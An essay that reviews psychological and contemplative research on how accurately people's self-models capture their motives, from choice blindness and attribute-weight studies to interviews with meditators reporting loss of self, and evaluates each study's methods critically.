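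Some other experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review bear more directly on motives. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that a person who overhears what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room is less likely to help when more people overhear it too. The researchers asked participants, both tactfully and bluntly, whether the presence of others had influenced them, and participants persistently said no. If they held back because they hoped someone else would go or feared looking foolish, their explanations left out a motive. But they may have known their motive and been ashamed to admit it.

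In an experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, people who were afraid of snakes listened to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when they saw a slide that warned of an electric shock, but not when they saw snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, but they did not describe themselves as less frightened of snakes. If their fear had weakened, their self-model correctly included it but represented it as stronger than it was.

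Nisbett and Wilson also found that, in most of the comparable studies that measured behaviour and self-reports at about the same time, behaviour changed but reported feelings and motives did not change significantly. They wrote to the investigators to ask how closely the two measures correlated. Three still had the data, and the correlation was close to zero in all three. One possible reason is that a rating of one's own fear is a cruder measure than the distance one will walk towards a snake, so the studies could have missed real changes in reported fear.

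In the clearest case of people mistaking the source of an attitude, students watched an interview with a college teacher who was either warm and enthusiastic or cold and intolerant. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version rated these traits as attractive, while most who saw the cold version rated them as irritating. The second group knew that they disliked him but reversed cause and effect. They denied that disliking him had affected their ratings and said that these traits had made them like him less.

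### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Comparing groups does not show which individuals were wrong. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would still have chosen the right-most pair, so some of those who denied that position influenced them may have been right. To identify one person's mistake, we would need to know what caused that person's choice.

Researchers can compare a person's explanation of an action with its likely cause by studying "split-brain" patients. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, each hemisphere receives visual information mainly from the opposite side, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a picture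 of a chicken claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The hemisphere that spoke had not seen the snow picture that guided P.S.'s left hand, so he left it out and invented a link between the shovel and the chicken. He knew the aim was to match pictures, so his mistake was about which picture he had chosen the shovel to match. The surgery had also removed the usual way for him to know this. His case shows that someone can fluently explain an action whose cause is hidden from them, but it doesn't show how often causes are hidden from people with intact brains.

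Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get a similar result from ordinary volunteers. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the volunteer had chosen it. In three of those six cases, he used a hidden second card to hand over the face the volunteer had not chosen.

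The researchers excluded two people who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these, or 13%, at the time. Interviews after the experiment raised the total to no more than 26%, even counting people who also picked out photographs nobody had swapped. Participants noticed more swaps when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

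Some participants gave reasons that could not have explained their original choice. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. In such cases, the experiment shows that a particular person has invented a motive. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Many reasons, such as "she has a nice face", would have fitted either woman.

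Raters who did not know which answers followed a swap of photographs found those answers just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, on which confabulation is the norm and any claim that a report is truthful needs defending. The similarity between the two sets of answers is poor evidence for this, because false reports could resemble truthful ones even if most reports were truthful. When participants received the photograph they had chosen, the researchers had no way to check whether the participants' reasons were true.

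The participants may also have known their reasons while choosing and then forgotten them. The researchers had roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness, so many preferences were probably weak. People also seldom have reason to suspect an experimenter of sleight of hand. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have noticed the swaps if asked to look for them.

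The basic effect has held up well. The team had already found it in three small studies on computer screens, in which participants detected between 19% and 37% of the swaps. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, repeated the face experiment with 80 new participants. The detection rate was 27.5%, according to Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, who then ran their own version in France. The effect also extends beyond pictures. When experimenters secretly switched samples of jam or tea, people who had tasted the jam or smelled the tea noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Choice blindness can also change what people later prefer.

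### What people can recall with help

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that people miss the swap because nothing prompts them to remember making the choice. Someone holding a photograph who is asked "Why did you choose it?" can answer by describing the face in front of them. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 students, but in some trials they replaced this question with a guided interview.

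In the guided trials, the interviewer returned the photograph face down and asked the student to go back to the moment when the two pictures appeared. He then asked what happened next, what the student looked at first, and how the student knew the decision was made. He never asked why, and he avoided mentioning features of the faces. Whenever students gave general explanations, he brought them back to the particular choice. After 17 to 45 minutes, the student turned the photograph over.

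| | Ordinary "why" question | Guided interview |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swap on seeing the photograph | 5 | 8 |
| Clearly identified the swapped photograph later | 4 | 9 |
| Identified it later with less certainty | 7 | 3 |
| Did not notice | 32 | 5 |
| Total trials | 48 | 25 |

Detection rose from 33% to 80%, although the guided students had waited much longer to see the photograph again. (The paper gives the number of guided trials as both 24 and 25, but this barely affects the result.) The improvement is smaller on a stricter measure. Students noticed the swap immediately in 32% of the guided trials, compared with 10% of the others.

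The interviewer had swapped the photographs himself, so he knew what he hoped the students would discover. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the students had chosen before the interview began, and that the transcripts show he did not describe the faces. This rules out the most obvious kind of hint, but not an encouraging tone. A second interviewer who did not know about the swap would have been a better safeguard.

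It is also unclear how much the students learned about their motives. Noticing the swap shows that they remembered which face they had chosen. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable too, since these drew on the same memories. But a shopper can remember which stockings she took and still not know that their position influenced her.

The students gave detailed descriptions. Some said they compared features by mentally laying one face over the other like tracing paper, and others imagined meeting the woman and saying hello. The researchers suggest that recordings of eye movements could confirm some of this, but such recordings could not show whether an imagined greeting determined a student's choice. The interviews probably prevent people from inventing reasons to fit the wrong photograph, but they provide much less evidence that people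 can discover a motive they had never noticed.

### Estimating weights from choices

Choice blindness experiments can reveal that people invented some of their reasons, but they do not measure how much each real reason mattered. To find out whether people misjudge the strength of their motives, researchers need to estimate that strength without relying on self-reports. They can do this by observing many choices between options that differ in several ways.

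Take the woman who was looking for a flat. Her actual weights were 0.6 for rent, 0.1 for light and 0.3 for commute, but she believed that they were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An observer who sees only her choices needs a rule that connects weights to choices. A common rule allows for some randomness. If *d* is flat A's total score minus flat B's, the probability that she chooses A is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

When the totals are equal, *d* is zero and the probability is one half. The further A is ahead, the closer the probability gets to 1.

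Flat A scored 5 points more than flat B for rent, 6 points less for light and the same for commute. With her actual weights, *d* is (0.6 × 5) − (0.1 × 6) = 2.4, which gives A a probability of 0.92. With the weights she believed she had, *d* is (0.2 × 5) − (0.5 × 6) = −2.0, which gives A a probability of 0.12. Her choice of A was almost eight times as probable under her actual weights as under the weights she believed she had.

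A second choice can strengthen the evidence. Suppose flat C scores 1 point more than flat D for rent, 5 points less for light and 1 point more for commute. The probability that she chooses C is 0.60 with the actual weights and 0.12 with the believed ones. If she chooses C, the probability of both choices together is 0.92 × 0.60, or about 0.55, with the actual weights and 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.014, with the believed weights. Her two choices are therefore nearly 40 times as probable with the actual weights.

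A computer can compare a huge number of possible weights in this way and find those that make the whole series of choices most probable. This works only if the features of the options vary somewhat independently. If cheap flats always had long commutes, for example, it would be hard to tell whether she cared a lot about rent or very little about commuting.

People may also choose without adding up scores. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, allowed for three shortcuts. A person may look at only one attribute, such as rent, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or notice only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. Combining these possibilities gives six methods, including the full weighted sum. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the weighted sum, though much of the earlier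 research had assumed that everyone did. If researchers assume the wrong method, they may estimate the weights badly and then blame the participant when the estimates don't match the weights the participant reported.

### How accurately people report their weights

Morris and colleagues recruited about 300 Americans online for each of three studies. In the first two, participants made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent, and in the third they chose between real films and later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes, or plot and dialogue for films. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards they rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said which shortcuts they had used.

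For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine estimated weights. A correlation of 1 means the two sets follow the same pattern exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Excluding people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
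| Each person's three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because around half the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute and could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. The third row shows that participants did more than recognise which attributes they had ignored. Someone who reported every weight as double its estimated value would still have a correlation of 1, but the average gap between reported and estimated weights was also small, at 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

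These results are better than experts expected. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and others with relevant training, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80, and none predicted a higher one. The studies' participants were less accurate about their method, though they still did much better than the 17% expected from guessing.

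Nisbett and Wilson could accept that people are often right in such a task, because they expect accurate reports when the attributes are noticeable and are plausible reasons for the choice, as they were for choosing a home. But they attribute this accuracy to general beliefs that an outsider could also apply. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing new participants, called observers, all the choices that one original participant had made. The observers then estimated that person's weights and earned more money if they were accurate.

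The original participants still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. An outsider can learn a good deal from someone's choices, but the person choosing seems to have more information. It may come from introspection, or from memories of past choices and beliefs about oneself that the observer doesn't share. The second explanation looks less likely because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and neither were observers who were demographically similar to the person they were judging. Morris and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out the second explanation.

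Individual accuracy also varied widely around the averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. People who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate.

This is the most direct evidence on how far people misjudge the weight of their motives, and it suggests that their errors are often small. The study was less suited to finding motives that people overlook, because it gave participants a list of nine attributes and asked how much each one mattered. The man who phones his mother to avoid her reproaches might have rated "avoiding reproaches" accurately if it had appeared on a list, but in real life he would have to think of it himself. The researchers also point out that people may be less aware of their motives, or less honest about them, in social situations, where admitting a bias is embarrassing.

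A study of food choices suggests the opposite. Farber (2026), in a student thesis, asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes. Only 12.9% gave the highest rank to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. Some of this mismatch may come from poor estimates, because 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed a large number. Food could also be a harder case, since taste and habit affect meals in ways a table of attributes does not capture. Researchers have since adapted the design of Morris and colleagues to test language models.

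### Motives in stories and questionnaires

These experiments all start with a particular choice, but the psychologists David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger were interested in broader motives that last for years, such as the need to achieve things or to have power over others. In 1989 they argued that people have "implicit" motives, which they may not be able to report, and "self-attributed" motives, which they believe they have.

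Psychologists measure self-attributed motives with questionnaires. To measure implicit motives, they ask people to write short stories about ambiguous pictures, rather than describe themselves, and then count certain themes in the stories. For example, someone who sees a picture of two people in a laboratory might write about a scientist determined to make a better discovery than her rivals. Coders would count this towards the writer's score for need for achievement.

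If both methods measured the same motives, people who called themselves ambitious would tend to write about ambition. Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss combined the results of earlier studies in 2014 and found an average correlation of only about 0.13, which means that one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the other.

The low correlation might mean that people are badly wrong about how strong their motives are, or leave some out. But people invent stories for one measure and rate statements about themselves for the other, and this difference in format could make the results differ even if both measures concerned the same motive. Stories also vary from one picture to the next, which makes the story scores less reliable.

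Unreliability alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose the story measure has a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.8, where 1 would mean no random error. The highest correlation to expect would then be the square root of 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.63. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.13 by 0.63 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.21, which is still low. This correction accounts for random error but not for the possibility that writing stories and answering questionnaires call for different abilities.

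McClelland and his colleagues argued that implicit motives predict what people do spontaneously over long periods, while self-attributed motives predict deliberate choices when others' expectations are clear. A manager might say that achievement matters to her and choose a demanding course when her employer offers one, but rarely set herself difficult tasks when nobody is watching. If the two measures consistently predict different behaviour, neither is just a less accurate version of the other.

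Even then, her questionnaire answers would not be simply false. She does have a motive to choose the demanding course, and she may be right about this motive but wrong to think that it extends to the rest of her life. The low correlation is evidence that one kind of self-report gives an incomplete picture of people's motives, but it doesn't rule out that they could learn more by looking back over what they have done.

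### Wanting without reported liking

Some experiments look for motives that affect behaviour without a matching change in how people say they feel. In a 2005 study, Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed people happy or angry faces too briefly to notice, followed at once by a visible neutral face. The participants then poured themselves a drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after the happy faces than after the angry ones, but did not report feeling any better.

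The thirsty participants presumably knew that they were drinking because they were thirsty, but they missed something that made the drink more or less attractive. If this was a brief emotional reaction, as the researchers think, their self-models left out a motive. But they may have felt a slight change in mood that the rating scales didn't detect, or that had passed by the time they answered. The samples were small, so the result needs independent replication before it can count as strong evidence.

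Lamb and colleagues found a more striking mismatch in 1991, in a small group of former opioid users. The volunteers could press a lever to earn injections of either a placebo or morphine at various doses. They reported no more effect from the lowest dose of morphine than from the placebo, yet they kept pressing the lever only for the morphine.

Berridge uses results like these to distinguish wanting something from liking it. The volunteers' behaviour suggests that a drug can keep someone working for it even when they report no pleasure from it. People usually want what gives them pleasure, so they can easily assume that pleasure is why they want it. If the volunteers had said they kept pressing the lever "because it makes me feel good", they would have attributed their behaviour to a pleasure that, by their own ratings, they had not felt.

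A volunteer could instead have said that he wanted the injection but didn't know why, which would have been accurate but incomplete. The volunteers rated the drug's effects, not their own motives, so the ratings don't show whether their self-models included the wanting itself. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the volunteers how much they wanted each injection and compare the answers with how hard they worked for it.

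## What deep meditators report and what others observe

Most experiments on stated motives show people being wrong about a single choice or feeling. Some meditators report a much larger change, in which the self that wants and decides fades or disappears from their self-model. If their motives depended on that self, their behaviour should change too. Researchers have studied this mainly by interviewing the meditators, and occasionally by asking the people they live with.

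### Martin's interviews

Martin uses the term persistent non-symbolic experience (PNSE) for lasting states that people call enlightenment, nondual awareness or union with God. He chose it partly because potential participants would accept it. A state had to have lasted at least a year to count as persistent.

He searched books and public documents for people who said they lived in such a state, wrote to them, and asked them to suggest others. Participants also had to belong to a community that supported their claim. Over three years he met 319 people individually, mostly in their own homes, and most interviews lasted 6 to 12 hours. On average they were 54 years old and had been in PNSE for about ten years. Most had meditated or practised contemplative prayer, but about 14% had done neither.

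The interviews covered sense of self, thought, emotion, perception and memory. Martin sorted the answers into clusters, which he calls "locations" because "stages" or "levels" would imply that some are better than others. About 95% of participants fitted one of the first four locations.

| | Sense of self | Emotion | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | Larger than before, but still with a centre | Positive and negative, though negative emotions pass quickly | Present |
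| Location 2 | No central point from which they perceive | Increasingly positive | A growing sense that "there is no doer" |
| Location 3 | A faint individual self, merging with God or an all-pervasive consciousness | One constant mixture of joy, love and compassion | Present |
| Location 4 | No individual self | Usually none | None |

The sense of agency doesn't fade steadily along this sequence, since people at Location 3 reported having it and many at Location 2 did not. Thoughts about oneself do become steadily rarer, and people who had settled into Location 4 generally reported none. They also said that they couldn't make decisions, and that life unfolded while they watched. These are the most dramatic reports, but they come from few people, and Martin can't say how many because he had done much of the interviewing before he noticed the clusters.

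Some descriptions changed under questioning. Many participants said that all thought had stopped, yet they still used thought to solve problems and run their lives. They turned out to mean thoughts about themselves, which they nearly always said had decreased by 80% to 95%. People at Location 4 who reported no emotion could still mention feeling frustrated. In such cases the self-model may have been accurate even though the first self-description was too sweeping.

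Most participants noticed the change immediately, but a minority noticed it only hours, months or even years later. Some of this minority knew their tradition's descriptions of the state well and had been examining themselves for signs of it. It seems that a person's sense of self can change a great deal before they believe it has changed.

### What stayed the same

The executive who reported being unable to make decisions kept advising institutions. Others at Location 4 included a doctoral student at a major university and a young professor with a promising career. Martin found that participants generally kept their mannerisms, hobbies, politics, and tastes in food and clothes. They seldom took up or gave up environmentalism, for example. Many expected to have to explain themselves at work and were puzzled when a whole day passed without anyone noticing a difference. The main exception was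 people who had been depressed, whose improvement others could see.

A lasting taste for certain foods or causes is a disposition, so some of these people's motives apparently survived a radical change in their self-models. At Location 4, these motives survived even though the self-model no longer included anyone who could have them. Researchers disagree about how such people keep acting.

However, much of the evidence that others noticed nothing comes from the participants themselves. Martin doesn't report interviewing their colleagues, who may have noticed something and kept quiet. When participants told their families about the change, the families often worried and the participants dropped the subject, which would have discouraged relatives from commenting. Apart from one old friend, Martin had also met few if any of the participants before their transition, so he could rarely compare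 their behaviour before and after it himself.

A steady career is also a crude measure of motives. A professor whose ambition had halved might teach the same courses for another ten years because she had a contract and a mortgage. Several participants did change their lives by leaving situations that disturbed their inner peace, in some cases through divorce. People at Location 2 often felt that every situation had a correct choice, and many made that choice even when it seemed illogical or socially unacceptable. Friends and relatives could have reported whether these decisions were out of character.

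### Calm under strain

Martin began checking on participants under stress after hearing from people who had lost PNSE. He came across 17 such people, who had been in the state for between just over a year and 23 years. Nine had lost it during an extremely stressful period. One woman had been in PNSE for five years when her father died, her son fell so ill that he was unlikely to survive, and her husband left her. She said she had felt her usual calm until the state disappeared.

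Martin then kept in touch with participants and asked about events in their lives. On three occasions a participant seemed to be under enough strain to justify a follow-up visit. One was a retired doctor in his sixties, at Location 2, whom Martin had known for more than 20 years. The doctor's father and sister had died within a week, and he was also dealing with a serious problem involving one of his children.

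Martin arranged to have dinner with the doctor and his long-term girlfriend, and took an associate researcher along. The associate talked to the girlfriend alone at the bar and asked about signs of stress. At the table, Martin casually asked the doctor the same questions.

The doctor said he felt deeply peaceful and positive, and reported no stress. His girlfriend said he was sleeping badly, his appetite was off, his mood had changed and his muscles were much tenser than normal. His sex drive had fallen and his health was suffering. The doctor had noticed none of this, although he was trained to recognise such signs. Martin writes that he observed the same thing in the other two participants, but does not say who saw the signs or what they were.

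"Stress" can mean a feeling of distress or a condition of the body. If the doctor meant the feeling, he may have been right, because grief could have disrupted his sleep without making him feel distressed. But he was unaware of the symptoms, so his self-model left out facts about his sleep and appetite. It is less clear that it left out a motive. If the strain disposed him to avoid company or lose patience with people, it was a motive in the broad sense. His girlfriend's remark about his mood is slight evidence of such an effect, but Martin doesn't describe anything the doctor did because of the strain.

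There are also more ordinary explanations. A recently bereaved man may tell a friend over dinner that he is fine, and a partner who expects grief may take any restless night as a sign of it. Martin had no comparison group of bereaved people without PNSE, who might overlook the same symptoms. He also had only three cases. Even if only half the people in PNSE were unaware of their stress in this way, all three people in a group would be unaware of it one time in eight. Recording the doctor's sleep with a wristband would have settled part of the question without relying on anyone's account.

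### Yoga sessions and bias tests

In Slate Star Codex's *The PNSE Paper*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes an earlier version of the study, based mainly on the first 50 people who gave long interviews. That version describes two further checks that Martin left out of the 2020 version.

Participants often said that PNSE had made them more aware of their bodies, so Martin arranged private yoga sessions for some of them and observed. The instructor would put her hand on a tense muscle and ask the participant to relax it, and participants often insisted that it was already completely relaxed. This is a better test than the dinner, since both people were judging the same muscle at the same time. Although it was still one person's judgement against another's, the sessions are reasonable evidence that these participants had less bodily awareness than they believed. They are not evidence that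 the participants had less than other people, since many people without PNSE also fail to notice tight shoulders.

Some participants also said they could no longer be racist or sexist. Martin asked them to take the online tests run by Project Implicit, a research group that studies unintended associations. All of them were white men, and all showed some racial or gender bias, including those who reported no emotion or agency. The tests measure how quickly people sort words and pictures, although the earlier report describes them as physiological. People get a score indicating a preference for white people if they sort faster when pleasant words share a key with white faces than when pleasant words share a key with Black faces.

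Readers commenting on the Slate Star Codex post disagreed about what such scores mean. One dismissed the tests, while another thought the underlying effects were reliable but should not be called racism or sexism. Published research gives some support to both views. The same person's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.5, so a single result is weak evidence about an individual. A 2013 meta-analysis by Frederick Oswald and colleagues found that the scores predicted discriminatory behaviour only weakly. People may also respond quickly because they know a stereotype, even if it doesn't influence how they treat others.

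Most white Americans who take the race test show some preference for white people, so these men's results were ordinary. The results count against the men's belief that they could no longer be biased, but don't show that a biased motive affected anything they did.

### Memory and certainty

Some participants underestimated themselves, so boasting alone doesn't explain their mistakes. Martin found that people near or at Location 4 often reported great difficulty remembering their own lives, but in conversation they supplied plenty of personal history and seemed to recall it as well as people at earlier locations. Many also thought their short-term memory was failing. Most could accurately recall earlier parts of the interview, though Martin did see a few forget what someone had said moments before.

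Martin suggests that memories no longer came to his participants unprompted, so the memories seemed lost, although a specific question could still bring them back. A woman who never finds herself thinking about her school days may similarly conclude, mistakenly, that she has forgotten them. However, Martin gave no memory tests and could seldom check whether participants' stories were true.

Participants were right about one problem, their increasing trouble remembering appointments from Location 2 onwards. They still managed routine tasks such as collecting a child from school. Martin saw their reminder lists on televisions and doors and near toilets. The lists are good evidence because participants had written them to get through the day, not to persuade a researcher. They also show that people who said they couldn't take any action of their own were still arranging to get to the doctor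 on time.

Participants were usually very certain about what PNSE had revealed to them. Christians who moved from Location 3 to Location 4 lost the sense of God's presence that their earlier certainty had rested on, but often felt more certain than before. People tended to regard their current location as the ideal form of PNSE, even if they had argued for a different one when they were there. Some moved forward and then back, and preferred their current location each time.

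A changing preference need not involve a mistake, since someone can sincerely like each home best while living there. But if a person is sure at Location 3 that an all-pervasive consciousness exists, and just as sure at Location 4 that it doesn't, she was wrong at one of them, and she can't tell which from how certain she felt.

This certainty also affected how participants judged each other. When Martin told a Theravada Buddhist teacher at Location 2 about someone with no emotion or agency, the teacher insisted that the person was stuck in a jhana, a temporary state of deep concentration. He was so sure that he entered the jhana himself and let Martin interview him in it for comparison. Later, one of his most advanced students moved into the condition he had dismissed. The teacher then accepted that it might be genuine PNSE, and eventually experienced it himself.

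Most participants also believed that nobody could lose PNSE. When they heard about people who had lost it, they often replied that those people had probably never fully had it. This reply protects the belief from any counterexample. Participants who knew someone who had lost PNSE were more willing to accept that it could happen to them.

### Weaknesses of the interview study

Martin recruited people who already claimed to be in PNSE and asked them to recommend others, so many of them may have shared teachers, books and vocabulary. Of those who gave the information, 78% were men, and 72% of participants lived in the United States. Martin did all the research in English and had no comparison group. He also gave participants standard personality and lifestyle questionnaires but has not published the results.

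A later phase of his research suggests how much recruitment can affect the results. About 70% of the people he interviewed said they had entered PNSE instantly and 30% gradually. When he induced it in new participants with a four-month programme of meditation and positive psychology, the proportions were reversed.

Martin also conducted the interviews himself. He spent the first 30 to 60 minutes learning each participant's vocabulary, and later often summarised answers back to them. This probably helped him understand people who found their experience hard to describe, but it may have steered them towards his categories. He shared interviews with affiliated researchers for comment, which is a weaker check than having someone sort the answers without knowing what he expected.

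He writes that participants couldn't have known how others had answered. But he also says he often put participants in touch with one another during the research, as he did with the Buddhist teacher, and that their conversations greatly improved his understanding. Participants who met this way might well have begun to describe their experiences in similar ways, so the similarities between their reports are weaker evidence for distinct locations than they would be if nobody had met.

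Martin also has a commercial interest in presenting these lasting states as attractive and attainable, because he has sold courses, including the Finders Course, that aim to bring them about. This casts more doubt on his claims about well-being than on the stress cases, which suggest that participants can be wrong about how calm they are.

### Practitioners who ran into difficulty

Independent interviews confirm that some meditators lose their sense of agency, but these accounts are less positive. In *‘I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here’*, Lindahl and Britton (2019) analysed interviews with 68 Western practitioners of Theravada, Zen and Tibetan Buddhism. The interviewers did not ask directly about the sense of self, but 49 practitioners described at least one of six types of change in it.

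| Change in | What practitioners described | Number reporting it | Number distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative self | Their life story or identity changed or fell apart | 15 | 8 |
| Ownership | Thoughts, emotions or parts of the body no longer seemed theirs | 10 | 4 |
| Agency | Ordinary actions felt involuntary or seemed to have no doer | 15 | 6 |
| Embodiment | The self seemed to move within the body or leave it | 16 | 9 |
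| Boundaries | The division between the self and other people or the world shifted or dissolved | 34 | 12 |
| Basic self | They felt that they were not there or did not exist | 14 | 9 |

One woman stopped on a staircase and wondered who had made her climb it. Another kept feeding herself and going to the bathroom "on this sort of automatic pilot", with no sense that she was doing it. A mother who felt she was located several inches outside her body kept up her children's bedtime routine for a year, kissing them goodnight while feeling nothing for them. Her behaviour might have looked much the same from outside, but she knew something was badly wrong. By contrast, the doctor whose father and sister had died reported only peace.

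Of the 15 people who lost their sense of agency, six had difficulty functioning as a result. People who reported more of the six changes were also more likely to have difficulty functioning, though the correlation was modest (0.35). Lindahl and Britton deliberately recruited people who had had challenging or unexpected experiences, so their figures don't measure how often meditation causes harm. Martin's participants, on the other hand, may give too favourable an impression, because people whose loss of agency had left them unable to work were less likely to describe themselves as enlightened. Neither study can show what typically happens to someone who loses the sense of agency.

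The change can also be very brief. During walking meditation, one of Lindahl and Britton's practitioners suddenly knew that nobody was walking. A moment later she was congratulating herself on achieving awareness of not-self. She had presumably wanted to succeed at meditation all along, and that motive persisted while her sense of self was absent. She noticed the pride at once, so her self-model may have left out the motive only for an instant.

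### Monastics who deny the self and fear its end

Buddhist philosophers have long argued that people fear death because they wrongly believe in a lasting self. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who reject this belief fear death less. The study compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans. The monastics rejected a lasting self far more firmly than any other group. When asked how similar they would be in five years to the person they were now, all the monastics answered zero.

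| | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in an unchanging core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| Hindus in India | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) |

The monastics also reported by far the greatest fear that death would destroy the self. Their overall fear of death was similar to that of most other groups, as measured by the full questionnaire, which also covered matters such as the effect on their families. Nichols and colleagues asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer, and the scholars' average for fear of the self's destruction was only 2.23.

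In another test, participants imagined they had six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same illness. The researchers repeated the choice as the benefit to the stranger rose from a month or less to more than five years. Of the monastics, 72% kept the medicine every time, compared with 26% to 34% of the Hindus and the two American groups.

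The monastics reported their fear themselves, so they were neither hiding it nor unaware of it. If their self-models were wrong, they were wrong about what the doctrine did for them. Almost all of them (95%) said they coped with the prospect of death by reflecting that no self stays the same over time. Either this thought gave them little comfort, or they would have been even more afraid without it. We can't tell which from a single survey, because it doesn't show how frightened they were before their training.

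The monastics' high fear scores may also have come from misreading the scale. On the question about a core self, 1 meant strong disagreement and 7 strong agreement. The fear questionnaire ran the other way, from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the numbers afterwards. The monastics' score of 5.74 was therefore an average answer of 2.26. If many of them thought 7 still meant agreement, they meant to deny the fear, almost exactly as strongly as the scholars thought they should. The medicine results make this explanation less likely, because they also suggest strong concern for self-preservation and don't depend on the direction of a scale. But those choices were hypothetical, and a monk might value his life for the good he could do with it.

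Nichols and colleagues suspect the monastics' belief does not go very deep. When people remember their first kiss, it seems to have happened to them, however much they have changed since. The researchers think such memories sustain a sense of being the same person that philosophical conviction does not remove. Buddhist tradition similarly distinguishes a belief in the self that people acquire from doctrine and can give up by reasoning from an innate grasping at the self that only prolonged meditation can dislodge. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so the results can't show whether people like Martin's participants would be less afraid.

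Regular practice may not make people more modest either. In a 2018 study, Jochen Gebauer and colleagues followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four weeks. Participants rated themselves more favourably after practising than when they hadn't practised, though teachers of both disciplines often say that practice quietens the ego. Good mood might explain part of this rise. To show that people's self-models diverged from their motives, the researchers would also need to know whether participants believed that practice had made them humbler.

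### Meditation and awareness of intentions

Meditation may also make a self-model more accurate. One Zen practitioner in Lindahl and Britton's study was cleaning a sink when he noticed that he was doing it because he thought a good Buddhist would. For the rest of the day he saw how his other actions supported the same story about himself, which made him sad. He may have discovered a motive that his self-model had left out, or he may have come up with a plausible theory and then applied it to everything he did.

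Researchers have tested a much narrower kind of self-awareness with a task that Benjamin Libet and colleagues introduced in 1983. A participant watches a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, moves whenever they feel like it, and then reports where the light was when they first felt the urge to move. This takes fine judgement, since the light travels about 14 degrees in a tenth of a second.

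In *Metacognition of intentions in mindfulness and hypnosis*, Lush, Naish and Dienes (2016) treat the time at which people report feeling an urge to move as a judgement about their own mental state. According to *Illusory Temporal Binding in Meditators*, their study and another by Dienes and colleagues found that mindfulness meditators place the urge earlier than non-meditators do. This might mean meditators are more accurate about their intentions.

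An earlier answer is not necessarily more accurate, because nobody has an independent record of when a person became aware of an urge. Libet compared the reports with a gradual build-up of electrical activity in the brain that begins before the reported time of the urge. But *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (Lush and Dienes, 2019) describes a newer view that the build-up is an artefact of aligning many recordings to the moment of movement. Another possibility is that meditators notice the same sensations as everyone else but are more willing to call a faint one an urge.

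Even perfect accuracy on Libet's task would show little about whether meditators know most of their motives. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes intentions about distant goals, plans for acting in the present situation, and the signals that guide a movement. Libet's task concerns the last two. A meditator might detect the urge to lift her finger sooner than other people do and still not know that she volunteers at the retreat centre to impress its director.

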